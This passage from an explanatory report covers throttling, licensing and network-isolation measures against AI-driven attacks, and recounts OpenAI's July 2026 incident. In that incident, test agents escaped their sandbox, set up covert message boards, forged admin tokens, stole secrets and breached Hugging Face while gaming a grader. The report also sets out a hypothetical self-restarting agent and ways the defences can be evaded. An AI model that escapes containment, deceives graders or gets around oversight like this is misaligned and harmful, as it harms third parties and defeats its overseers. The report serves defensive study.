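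The mechanism that throttles a chip can be separate from the one that decides when to throttle it. The signal to throttle could come from a circuit on the chip that detects dangerous behaviour, which would require progress in understanding what happens inside models. It could also come from an outside authority as a cryptographically signed order, but someone with physical control of the machine might block the order by unplugging the network cable.

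The four mechanisms restrict two kinds of fast memory. All of a GPU's cores share the L2 cache, which stores recently used data. Each core also has its own "shared memory", divided into banks that the core can read at the same time. Ma and Forzani tested the mechanisms on a model of Nvidia's older A100 in Accel-Sim, which simulates a GPU clock cycle by clock cycle. They ran the matrix multiplications that take up most of a language model's time. The table shows the loss of speed at the most restrictive setting, which leaves an eighth of the resource or makes the delay eight times as long.

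| Mechanism | What the circuit does | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | Keeps new data out of part of the cache | 80% | 3% |
| L2 delay | Holds each request to the cache for extra cycles | 3% | 80% |
| L2 bandwidth | Limits how often the cache may reply | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access | Lets each core read fewer banks at once | 63% | 17% |

At an 80% loss of speed, the same work takes five times as long. This delay is probably the most useful of the four mechanisms against an agent, because *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) finds that agents spend most of their model time on decode. But once a chip handles somewhere between 500 and 1,000 requests at the same time, decode starts to behave like prefill, and the other three mechanisms work better.

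The throttles act almost at once. The slowest, which limits L2 cache size, takes about 80,000 clock cycles to settle, or 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error. Checking the signature on an order sent from outside would probably take longer than applying the throttle. Each mechanism needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, a negligible addition to a GPU.

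The L2 throttles also slow most other work much less. Ma and Forzani ran six programs from areas such as scientific computing and graphics, and all but one slowed far less than the language model. The exception was a physics simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. But the L2 throttles apply to the whole chip, so they would slow an innocent customer's language model on the same GPU as much as the attacker's.

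The fivefold figure may be too high for a long-running agent. During decode, the L2 delay hardly affects attention, the operation in which a model uses the earlier text. Attention took up little of the run time in the simulations, which had at most 4,096 tokens of earlier text. Agents build up much longer histories, and Luo and colleagues allowed theirs up to 131,000 tokens. Attention takes more time as the history grows, so the delay matters less. Ma and Forzani expect their results to carry over to newer GPUs, which use the same kinds of memory, but nobody has measured the effect on a real chip.

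Ma and Forzani think a capable agent would gain little by rewriting its own software to get around the limits, since the programs they tested already adapt well to the hardware. The agent could switch to a simpler model, but they count that as a success.

### How much time throttling buys

Suppose an attack takes 2,000 actions, and each depends on the result of the one before. An action takes 20 seconds, of which the model computes for 15 and the rest goes on running a scan or waiting for a server. The whole attack takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. If a defender slows the computation fourfold, each action takes 65 seconds and the attack takes about 36 hours. In general,

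T = N(k · t_model + t_other)

where T is the length of the attack, N the number of actions, k the factor by which the defender slows the model, and t_model and t_other the normal times for computation and for everything else in one action. The defender gains N(k − 1) · t_model, which is 25 hours in this example. That is enough time to reset passwords and warn victims, and for a 12-hour session token to expire. It would not have covered the ten days that Anthropic needed to map the GTG-1002 operation.

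The gain depends heavily on how much of each action is computation, and measurements of this share vary. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* puts the model's share of the run time at 71 to 98%. In *TraceLab* (2026), which covers coding agents, generation takes 41% of the response time and tools take 60%, with a slight overlap. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) finds that tools take 54 to 73%. None of these agents was carrying out an attack, and an attack with long network scans could well have a low share of computation. The next table keeps the 2,000 actions of 20 seconds each and varies the share.

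| Model's share of each action | Twofold slowdown | Fourfold slowdown | Tenfold slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (6 seconds) | 14 hours | 21 hours | 41 hours |
| 75% (15 seconds) | 19 hours | 36 hours | 86 hours |
| 95% (19 seconds) | 22 hours | 43 hours | 106 hours |

Throttling slows an agent much less if it often waits for a person. In the sessions that *TraceLab* covers, the human was thinking for 92% of the time, and generation took only about 3%. Slowing generation fourfold would lengthen such a session by about 10%.

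Late detection reduces the gain too. If the defender notices the 11-hour attack after eight hours, 1,440 actions are complete, and slowing the remaining 560 gains the defender seven hours instead of 25. By then, the agent may also have finished the part of the attack that needed a model. Ransomware that is already encrypting files runs on the victim's own processors, and a bulk download of stolen data continues at network speed.

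Attackers who spread their work over several providers lose even less time. If the 2,000 actions can run in parallel and the attacker divides them among agents at four providers, the attack takes 2 hours and 47 minutes. If one provider then throttles its agent fourfold and the attacker shifts work to the other three, the attack takes only about 35 minutes longer. A provider that acts alone could easily think the throttling had worked, because the agent on its own machines has slowed down.

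An attacker can also get around throttling by switching to a smaller model. In the original example, a throttled action takes 65 seconds instead of 20. If a weaker model can still run at 20 seconds per action under the throttle, switching saves time unless it needs more than 3.25 times as many actions, which it probably won't on easy targets. Throttling also has less effect on small models because they spend less time computing. If the model computes for only two seconds per action, a fourfold slowdown over 2,000 actions delays the attack by 3.3 hours.

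### Chips that need a licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission. A throttle that waits for an outside order does nothing if the order never arrives, and Petrie argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip whose location is unknown and whose owner has shielded it and taken it offline.

The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Every block controls a simple but essential function, such as sending data left or right, and holds an allowance of operations. To top up the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser. This could be a national regulator or a group of countries. If the authoriser approves, it creates a licence by signing the number with its private key. The block checks the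 signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit, and adds to its allowance if the signature is valid. An old licence can't be reused because the block generates a different number for each request.

Every operation uses one unit of the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, and the chip's calculations go wrong. To refuse permission, the authoriser stops signing.

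To defeat this design, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them, then do the same on the next chip, whereas most security designs fail if an attacker finds one weak point. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. The main goal is to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, a much larger operation than a single server running one agent.

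### Can a licence stop an attack in progress?

Petrie suggests that licences could last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop legitimate chips, but this also means that refusing to renew a licence stops a chip slowly. If licences last three days and the authoriser stops signing when the 11-hour attack begins, the current licence lasts another day and a half on average and has only about a 15% chance of running out before the attack ends. One of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences a day. At that rate the chip would stop after six hours on average, which would interrupt most such attacks, but every legitimate user would need a connection that never fails for more than 12 hours.

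The allowance also counts operations rather than hours, so it lasts about twice as long on a chip running at half its usual load. An attacker could therefore save up allowance by leaving chips idle. Throttling a chip also makes its licence run out later.

But the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If a building operator briefly cuts the electricity, the chips need new licences before they can work again, and the authoriser can refuse to issue them. In an emergency, licences may therefore be more useful for preventing chips from resuming work than for shutting them down.

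The authoriser would also have to know which chips to refuse. Petrie leaves that decision outside the design.

The scheme depends on the authoriser's private keys, and a thief with one could sign unlimited licences. To reduce this risk, Petrie proposes keeping keys in tamper-resistant hardware, requiring several independent parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using different keys is very important because the matching public key is wired into the chip and can't be replaced after a theft. Requiring several signatures also makes it easier to block a licence. If every party has to sign, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing, including one that an attacker has bribed or hacked.

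If an attacker destroyed every copy of a key, the chips that depend on it would never work again. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several distant places, with strict physical security at each. This is a sensible precaution, although each backup adds a place from which a thief could steal the key.

An attacker could also cut the connection between the chips and the authoriser. Besides long licences, Petrie suggests satellite links or even carrying the numbers and licences by hand on storage devices. That could work for a large data centre with staff on site, but a small company with a few AI servers might not manage it in time, and its chips would stop even though nobody had accused it of anything.

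### What chips can do today

Defenders can already use request limits, quotas, power caps and clock settings, but Ma and Forzani's circuits exist only in simulation and Petrie's security blocks exist only as a design. Petrie earlier proposed a firmware version that would use security hardware already present in chips. This version could be ready sooner, but a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it by attacking a single point. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar operating licence in 2024. Axios reports that, according to the think tank, versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening, and countries would have to coordinate to ensure that all cutting-edge chips include it. Chips already sold without such circuits would keep running, so an attacker could avoid licences for some years by using older hardware.

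Nvidia firmly opposes these proposals, most of which concern its chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's blog, Reber writes that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He describes such switches as single points of failure and notes that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar rely on these GPUs. He compares them with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a built-in backdoor for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia has an obvious interest as the seller, but the objection is serious, and Petrie's precautions against stolen and deleted keys address the same danger. Nvidia accepts optional software controls that the user operates, but these don't help against an attacker who owns the machine.

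American lawmakers have concentrated on where chips are. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters of plans for a bill that would track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to prevent smuggling to China. Lawmakers may attach it to this year's defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia representatives privately said they could do this, even though the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the requirements "potentially infeasible". A defender could use location checks to find out which building a chip is in, and therefore whom to ask to disconnect it, but the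 checks themselves would not stop or slow the chip.

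## Cutting the network

Isolation takes a machine or workload off the network but leaves it powered. It requires no special chip or knowledge of the attacker's model, so defenders can use it where throttling isn't practical. But the AI agent keeps running, and how much isolation disrupts it depends on what it needs from the network.

### Isolating, stopping and powering off

Stopping a workload ends the program or shuts down the virtual machine it runs on. The files on disk remain, but everything in memory disappears. Terminating a cloud machine deletes it, often along with its disk. Powering off cuts the electricity before programs can save their data.

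*I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advises victims to identify the affected systems and isolate them immediately. If several systems are affected, it recommends taking the network offline at the switch, the device that connects the machines, because disconnecting them one by one may not be feasible. It recommends powering a machine down only if it cannot be disconnected, because powering down destroys evidence held in memory.

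That evidence could be especially valuable when the attacker is an AI agent. The program that runs the agent normally keeps in memory the attacker's instructions, a history of the agent's actions and the credentials the agent is using. These could lead investigators to other victims or other copies of the agent. If the attacker wrote nothing to disk, turning off the power erases them all.

Isolation also does less harm to an innocent customer. If a provider isolates the wrong machine, a long calculation can keep running on it, and the provider can reconnect the machine later. But a website on the machine would be offline until then, and a program that relies on a remote database might crash.

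Responders disagree about whether to collect evidence before or after isolating a machine. CISA's checklist puts isolation first, while a workflow in AWS's *Automate incident response and forensics* copies the machine's memory and disk before isolating it. Copying first makes sense against a slow intruder, since full isolation can lock out the investigators too, but it is riskier against an AI agent. A large AI server may have two terabytes of ordinary memory, which takes about 33 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second. An agent that acts every 20 seconds could take 100 more actions in that time. A reasonable compromise is to block every connection except one to the investigators' own machine.

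Isolating machines one at a time can also warn the attacker. CISA notes that intruders may watch a victim's communications to see whether anyone has noticed them, and may spread further or launch ransomware before the network goes down. It recommends isolating machines in a coordinated way and communicating by phone. Coordination matters more with AI agents, which could react while staff are still isolating machines.

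Some defenders prefer to watch an intruder for a while before cutting off its access. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes organisations that redirect an attacker to a sandbox, a closed environment where they can observe it. NIST warns that the delay can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems, and advises consulting the legal department first.

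### From one workload to a whole carrier

Defenders can isolate a single program, a company's entire network, or anything in between. The times in the table are rough estimates, measured from the decision to act.

| What defenders cut | Who acts | Time needed | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One workload's outbound traffic | Cloud customer or provider | Seconds for new connections, possibly days for open ones | Users of that workload |
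| A cluster's outside connections | Cluster owner or cloud provider | Minutes, if the rules are ready | Users of every service on the cluster |
| A building's links | Building operator | Minutes by remote command, longer by hand | Every tenant and their customers |
| Traffic to a block of addresses | Internet provider or carrier | Usually minutes | Everyone whose service uses those addresses |
| A hosting company's connections | The carriers that link it to the internet | Minutes to hours | All the company's customers |

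An agent on a cloud machine uses outbound traffic to reach its targets and send out stolen data. If its model runs elsewhere, the agent also needs it to get its next action. On AWS, a customer can block this traffic by moving the machine into a security group (a set of traffic rules) that allows nothing in or out.

However, this may not cut connections that are already open. As AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* explains, connections that AWS is tracking continue under the old rules until they time out. By default, they time out after 350 seconds of inactivity on most machines of the newest type and after five days of inactivity on all others, including the P6e-GB200, an AI server. An agent that sends a message every minute never reaches either limit, so a defender could isolate its machine, see no new connections, and wrongly conclude that the agent was cut off.

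A network access control list is a stricter filter that cuts existing connections immediately. But it applies to a whole subnet, a group of machines that share a range of addresses, so it can also interrupt workloads that aren't part of the attack. Customers who use AWS's separate network firewall can instead flush selected connections, which makes the firewall check them against the new rules.

Security groups also don't block lookups through AWS's domain name service, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Attackers can hide short messages in these lookups. AWS offers a separate firewall for the lookups, but a defender has to remember to use it.

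Automation can undo the isolation of a compromised machine. Alert Logic, a security company, tells AWS customers to check whether the machine belongs to an auto-scaling group, which adds and removes machines to match demand. Such a group may treat an isolated machine as broken, delete it along with all the evidence on it, and start a replacement that has the same vulnerability.

**Quarantining a cluster.** The machines in an AI cluster have fast internal links as well as connections to the outside. If the owner cuts only the outside connections, an agent on one machine can still use or attack the others. Cutting the internal links prevents this. It also stops any model spread over several machines, because the parts have to exchange data for every token, but a model that fits on one server keeps running.

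To disconnect a data centre from the network, the operator has to cut every link, including any backup over a mobile network or satellite. Data centres usually have links from several carriers so that one broken cable doesn't take them offline, and tenants may have private lines that the operator doesn't manage. Staff who normally control the equipment remotely need a separate management link or somebody on site to restore the connection, and an AI agent might be able to use that management link too.

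An internet provider can discard all traffic to an address or a block of addresses by sending it to a route that leads nowhere, which is called blackholing. Networks routinely do this to protect a customer from a flood of junk traffic. Blackholing usually blocks only incoming traffic, so the isolated machine can still send data but receives no replies. This prevents it from logging in to a server or querying a remote model, but it might still be able to take part in a flooding attack, which needs no replies.

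Blackholing an address can block innocent websites along with the attacker's, because many sites can share one address. The attacker can also move to a new address more easily than the innocent sites can. NIST suggests that organisations consider authorising their internet and cloud providers in advance to contain certain incidents automatically, such as large flooding attacks. The provider can then act in an emergency without calling the customer first, but for anything less obvious than a flood, the customer has to trust the provider's judgement about which traffic is hostile.

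**Disconnection by carriers.** A hosting company rents out servers and buys its internet connection from larger networks, called upstream carriers. If the company ignores complaints about its customers, the carriers can stop carrying its traffic. They don't need to identify the criminals among those customers, but the honest ones lose service too. Shutting down large parts of the internet would be even more drastic.

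### McColo, 2008

The best-measured disconnection is that of McColo, a Californian hosting company. According to Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, McColo's customers included fake pharmacies, sites with images of child sexual abuse, and the controllers of six major spam-sending botnets, which are networks of infected computers that take orders from a criminal's servers.

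On November 11, 2008, McColo's two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation. In *Another one bytes the dust*, Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, complains that it and others had been warning about McColo for several years. Persuading somebody to disconnect McColo took much longer than disconnecting it.

Spam fell immediately. Google measured a 70% drop and Spamhaus about 60%, although other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus attributes the low figures to mail systems that counted only spam that got past their blocklists, which already rejected most botnet traffic. Clayton's data from a British internet provider show how much it matters where spam is counted. On some days before the disconnection, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages to addresses that didn't exist, compared with about 50,000 a day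 afterwards.

The infected computers still had electricity, an internet connection and working malware, but they were receiving no instructions. eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* reports that the security company FireEye saw more than 450,000 of them trying and failing to reach their controllers.

Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) dates the first rise in spam to two weeks after the disconnection, and Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) puts the full recovery in the second half of March. The carriers therefore kept spam below its earlier level for about four months.

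Four days after the disconnection, McColo found a reseller that connected it to another carrier, Telia. Spamhaus assumes the reseller hadn't heard about the disconnection, and says the new connection lasted no more than a few hours, while Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control* quotes a report of about 12. During that time McColo sent up to 15 megabytes of data per second to servers in Russia, and computers in the Rustock botnet received the address of a new controller there, which allowed the botnet to survive.

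Srizbi, the largest of the botnets, had a fallback built into its malware. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) describes how about 500,000 infected machines could calculate a list of random-looking web domains and try each until a controller answered. FireEye worked out the calculation and registered the domains before the criminals could, but gave up after a few weeks because of the cost. The criminals then registered some of the domains and set up new controllers in Estonia. Some 100,000 machines could connect to them for about 13 hours, until somebody in Estonia disconnected the servers.

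Srizbi never fully recovered, but spammers could rent other botnets. The security company Sophos saw a sudden, large increase in spam from botnets with no connection to McColo. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) tracked the effect at individual sites. At a company in Tokyo, Srizbi sent 11.3 million of the 25.1 million spam messages received in June 2008, but only about 250,000 of the 13.5 million received in March 2009. Spam from all other sources barely changed, from 13.7 to 13.3 million. The company therefore received about half as much spam as before, but spam at a Japanese research network in the same study had almost returned to its old level by April.

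The criminals also became harder to disconnect. Google suspected that they were building sturdier botnets, or holding back their volume to avoid exposing another hosting company. When the American authorities shut down another provider, 3FN, in June 2009, spam fell by only 30%, according to *Q2 2009 spam trends* (2009), a Google post. Spamhaus also worried, though it was only guessing, that disconnecting McColo had disrupted police investigations into its customers.

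### A recent comparison

The 2025 action against Lumma, password-stealing malware that criminals could rent by subscription, had a similar result. Microsoft had found more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in two months. In May 2025, under a court order, it seized or blocked about 2,300 of the domains that Lumma relied on, while law-enforcement agencies took over the service's control panel. Microsoft redirected many of the domains to its own servers. Unlike cutting off a hosting company, this let Microsoft identify infected computers when they tried to reach the criminals.

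Lumma nevertheless came back faster than the spammers had. The security company Trend Micro reported in July 2025 that the number of accounts Lumma targeted had returned to roughly its usual level, and that Lumma's operators had moved to hosting companies less likely to cooperate with the police. Trend Micro counted targeted accounts rather than spam messages, so the comparison with McColo is loose. In both cases the operators remained free and rebuilt their infrastructure within months.

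A few months, or even a few weeks, is a long time compared with an 11-hour AI-driven attack, so disconnecting a hosting company could stop a particular attack even if the attacker returns later. But the McColo botnets were easy to paralyse because the infected machines needed outside instructions. An autonomous cyber agent with its own model can act without them.

### Can an agent work without a network?

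Cutting the network prevents an agent from reaching new targets, coordinating with its copies and sending data home. An agent whose model runs on somebody else's servers can't function at all without a network, and neither can malware such as LAMEHUG, but other agents may keep running.

Cutting the network interrupts an attack on targets elsewhere, but an agent whose model runs locally can keep doing work that needs only its own machine. It could search stolen documents for passwords, try to crack encrypted ones, or look for vulnerabilities in software it has already downloaded. If the defender reconnects the machine without removing the agent, the agent resumes the attack better prepared.

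Isolation fails more seriously when the target is on the same side of the cut as the agent. Ransomware can encrypt the disk of an isolated machine, and an agent inside a factory's network can still sabotage equipment after the factory loses its internet connection. An attacker could also program an agent to destroy data when it loses contact. In these cases, the defender should isolate the machine to protect everyone else and then quickly stop the workload, even though stopping it loses the evidence in memory. Some providers can instead pause a virtual machine, which halts the computing and preserves the memory, but this often doesn't work on machines with direct access to a GPU.

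An agent may also have another way to reach the internet. A laptop in an office might connect to a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and an attacker who owns the hardware can use a mobile phone when the internet provider cuts the line. An agent that sends 100,000 tokens of history, or about 400 kilobytes of text, to a remote model every 20 seconds needs only about 160 kilobits per second, which almost any mobile connection can provide. Tor, a network that passes encrypted traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, makes it harder for an internet provider to block particular destinations, because the provider can see only that the customer is using Tor.

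Cutting the main connection can greatly reduce the damage even if the agent can switch to a mobile link. Copying a terabyte of stolen data takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but more than nine days over a mobile link that uploads at 10 megabits per second. The agent can still receive orders and break into other systems over the slower link. If the agent is encrypting files, isolating it can save the machines it hasn't reached, though not the one it is on.

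The hardest decision may be when to reconnect. NIST recommends considering in advance how long a containment measure should last, whether a few hours, two weeks or permanently. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that defenders should not rely on time alone when an AI system is actively resisting control. If they lift the isolation before removing the system, it regains access to the network. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical agent that hides pieces of its model on consumer devices, together with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the agent when the authorities begin to relax their measures.

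This scenario concerns catastrophes rather than ordinary break-ins, and nobody has seen an agent do it. But the same problem exists on a smaller scale. A company that finds an agent on one server has to check the machines it contacted before the company isolated the server, while customers want the service back. Rebuilding the server from a clean copy is usually safer than trying to prove the old one is free of the agent. Rebuilding is much easier for a single web server than for a cluster of several hundred machines, so the owner of a large cluster will face more pressure to reconnect too early.

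## How OpenAI stopped its own agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They did this without being directed to, while looking for ways to pass the test. Between July 5 and July 29, OpenAI revoked credentials, took a service offline, stopped the agents' runs, blocked outbound traffic and locked away the main model, so the incident tested most of the steps short of cutting power. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives many of the times to the minute, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

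### Two early chances

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can write working exploits. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. In May, during training, agents found that they could leave each other notes on Artifactory and reach outside websites through it. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using Artifactory as a message board.

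On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of machines inside the research environment. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so the scan may have looked like part of the test. The agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and they kept using it until July 4.

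Late that day, heavy traffic from the agents made Artifactory unavailable. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of a full takeover. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. New workloads no longer received the login the agents had shared, and the rebuilt service blocked the requests that had made the agents administrators. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

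The repairs held only briefly. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed. But just after midnight on July 8, an agent reached a public website by another path, and that afternoon agents set up a new message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they posted messages by creating folders whose names contained the text, using requests that needed no login. Revoking credentials would not have blocked these requests. On July 9, the agents also got Artifactory to issue them access tokens valid for a year.

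### Why revoking the credentials failed

The responders had repaired the flaws they knew about, then restarted the same test with models that were just as likely to look for another way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

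OpenAI had also trained the main model, a research prototype it never meant to release, while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. In a later review, the company found that training had sometimes rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour and that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one training run. Taking away a login did not undo the effects of this training.

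The leaders of the July 5 response apparently didn't know about the message board, which a team at OpenAI had seen in May and on-call responders had identified on June 27. They dealt with a break-in to a package server, for which a rebuild and new credentials are a sensible remedy. Stopping the run on June 27 would have given OpenAI two weeks to find out what its agents were doing, though it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since a later test of the same model could have gone the same way.

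OpenAI was more cautious with another model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how that model, trained for long-running tasks, failed in unexpected ways during limited internal use. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, worked on the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. In the July 5 response, by contrast, it changed only Artifactory and the agents' access to it, and restarted the tests two days later.

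### Containment at Hugging Face

The agents broke into Hugging Face on Saturday, July 11. At 04:38, they obtained the internal settings of one of its servers, and 26 minutes later Hugging Face's credentials were on the message board for other agents to use. The agents first ran commands on one of its machines at 16:07. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

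Hugging Face could only shut the agents out, not stop them, because it did not know who was running them or on which model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, lists the steps it took. The company closed the weaknesses the attacker had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The disclosure gives no times for these steps, so there is no way to tell which slowed the agents most.

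Blocking suspicious outside addresses would probably have done little, because the agents sent commands to the compromised machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. A script on each machine checked the dataset every five seconds. To cut off the commands, the company had to find the dataset or clean the machines.

Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

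It is unclear how much these measures did to end the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of their runs ended early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. The number of attackers may therefore have fallen for reasons unrelated to anyone's defences. The attack continued, and other agents were still downloading Hugging Face's source code on July 13.

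### Modal and its customer

The agents launched part of the attack from Modal, a cloud company that runs AI workloads for its customers. One customer was running its own hacking test there, open to the internet without a login. On July 9, agents ran their first code in the test and then took full control of its container, the closed-off environment in which it ran. They used the container to relay requests, and on July 12 they connected it to Hugging Face's private network with a stolen key.

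Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI's agent had accessed Modal's systems, according to Modal. OpenAI's technical report specifies that the agents controlled the customer's container but did not break out of it, and Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." The two accounts are compatible because the container ran on Modal's machines.

Modal was therefore a cloud provider whose customer was the victim. Isolating one container would have disrupted the customer little, but somebody first had to notice the intrusion, and the agents used the container for more than three days. Strange code is normal in a hacking test, which may have helped the agents avoid notice. OpenAI doesn't say who eventually shut them out. Isolating the container would still have left them other routes, because they were relaying requests through public services such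 as website-screenshot tools.

### July 19 and 20

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Neither company had yet connected the attack to OpenAI's agents, which had turned back to OpenAI's internal network. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
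|---|---|
| July 19, 12:03 | The tool flags unusual use of Artifactory's access roles |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve one of the assigned test tasks |
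| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account created at 16:48 |

OpenAI began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. By then, the agents had read the secrets and taken over the machine. July 19 was a Sunday, and the June 27 alert and the July 5 investigation also fell on weekends. OpenAI doesn't say whether this slowed its response.

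This time, responders stopped the agents before cleaning up after them. In the first hours of July 20, they shut down six pods (small groups of programs on a cluster) that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used as message boards, and removed 22 administrator accounts. That day they also prevented anyone from launching ExploitGym and initially blocked all outbound network traffic from workloads in the research environment. They blocked access to Artifactory and later removed it from that environment.

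The order mattered because the agents could make their own credentials. Earlier agents had stolen the key that Artifactory uses to sign access tokens and left a copy where anyone on the system could read it. On July 19, agents running on a different model found the copy and used it to issue themselves a new administrator token. If responders had only deleted accounts, the agents could have regained access as long as they were running and the key still worked.

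Stopping the runs worked even though the agents had administrator access to a cluster. That cluster supported the sandboxes where the agents acted, but the models that chose the actions apparently ran elsewhere. The agents could therefore take over the sandboxes without gaining control of the computers that ran the models.

OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If the companies had compared their evidence on July 17, they might have stopped the agents before the agents read OpenAI's secrets.

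### Finding every copy of the model

OpenAI then had to prevent anyone from restarting the agents. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the main model's family, and the company had locked down the models' weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference with the main model and with models derived from it. OpenAI doesn't explain what was still running after July 23.

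In a public update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, staff shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family. It had received little traffic, which may be why they had missed it.

OpenAI therefore took ten days from the July 19 alert to shut down the last checkpoint it reports, even though it owned the machines and could search its own records. An outside defender who bans an account or isolates a server has much less chance of finding every copy. The search also shows that traffic is a poor guide to whether a model is still in use, because a copy that handles a few requests a day doesn't stand out. Somebody could still use that copy to start a new attack.

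### An easier case than most

OpenAI could stop the runs without getting a court order, persuading another company or interrupting a customer's service. It could also read the agents' messages and reasoning afterwards, which a cloud provider or the developer of an open-weight model usually can't do.

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive a shutdown. They often tried to deceive the automated grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. The technical report describes no copy of a model running outside OpenAI's systems. Criminals often prepare for a ban or a disconnection, so how quickly OpenAI stopped its agents once it decided to is a poor guide to other cases.

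But the same facts make the earlier delay more worrying. On June 27, OpenAI had the authority to intervene, and its staff knew which run was responsible. They let it continue because they misjudged what they were seeing. New legal powers or better technical controls would not have prevented that mistake.

### Further discoveries in September

After stopping the agents, OpenAI still didn't know everything they had done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, then came to see it as one result of models resorting to unacceptable methods on hard tasks. That meant searching other training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour.

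By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases, its models may have bypassed security controls or disrupted an online service. In others, they had posted what OpenAI calls "agent spam", material on websites that somebody had to clean up. On September 25, the company added that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services before the new safeguards were in place. The break-in at Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found, and its review was still going on.

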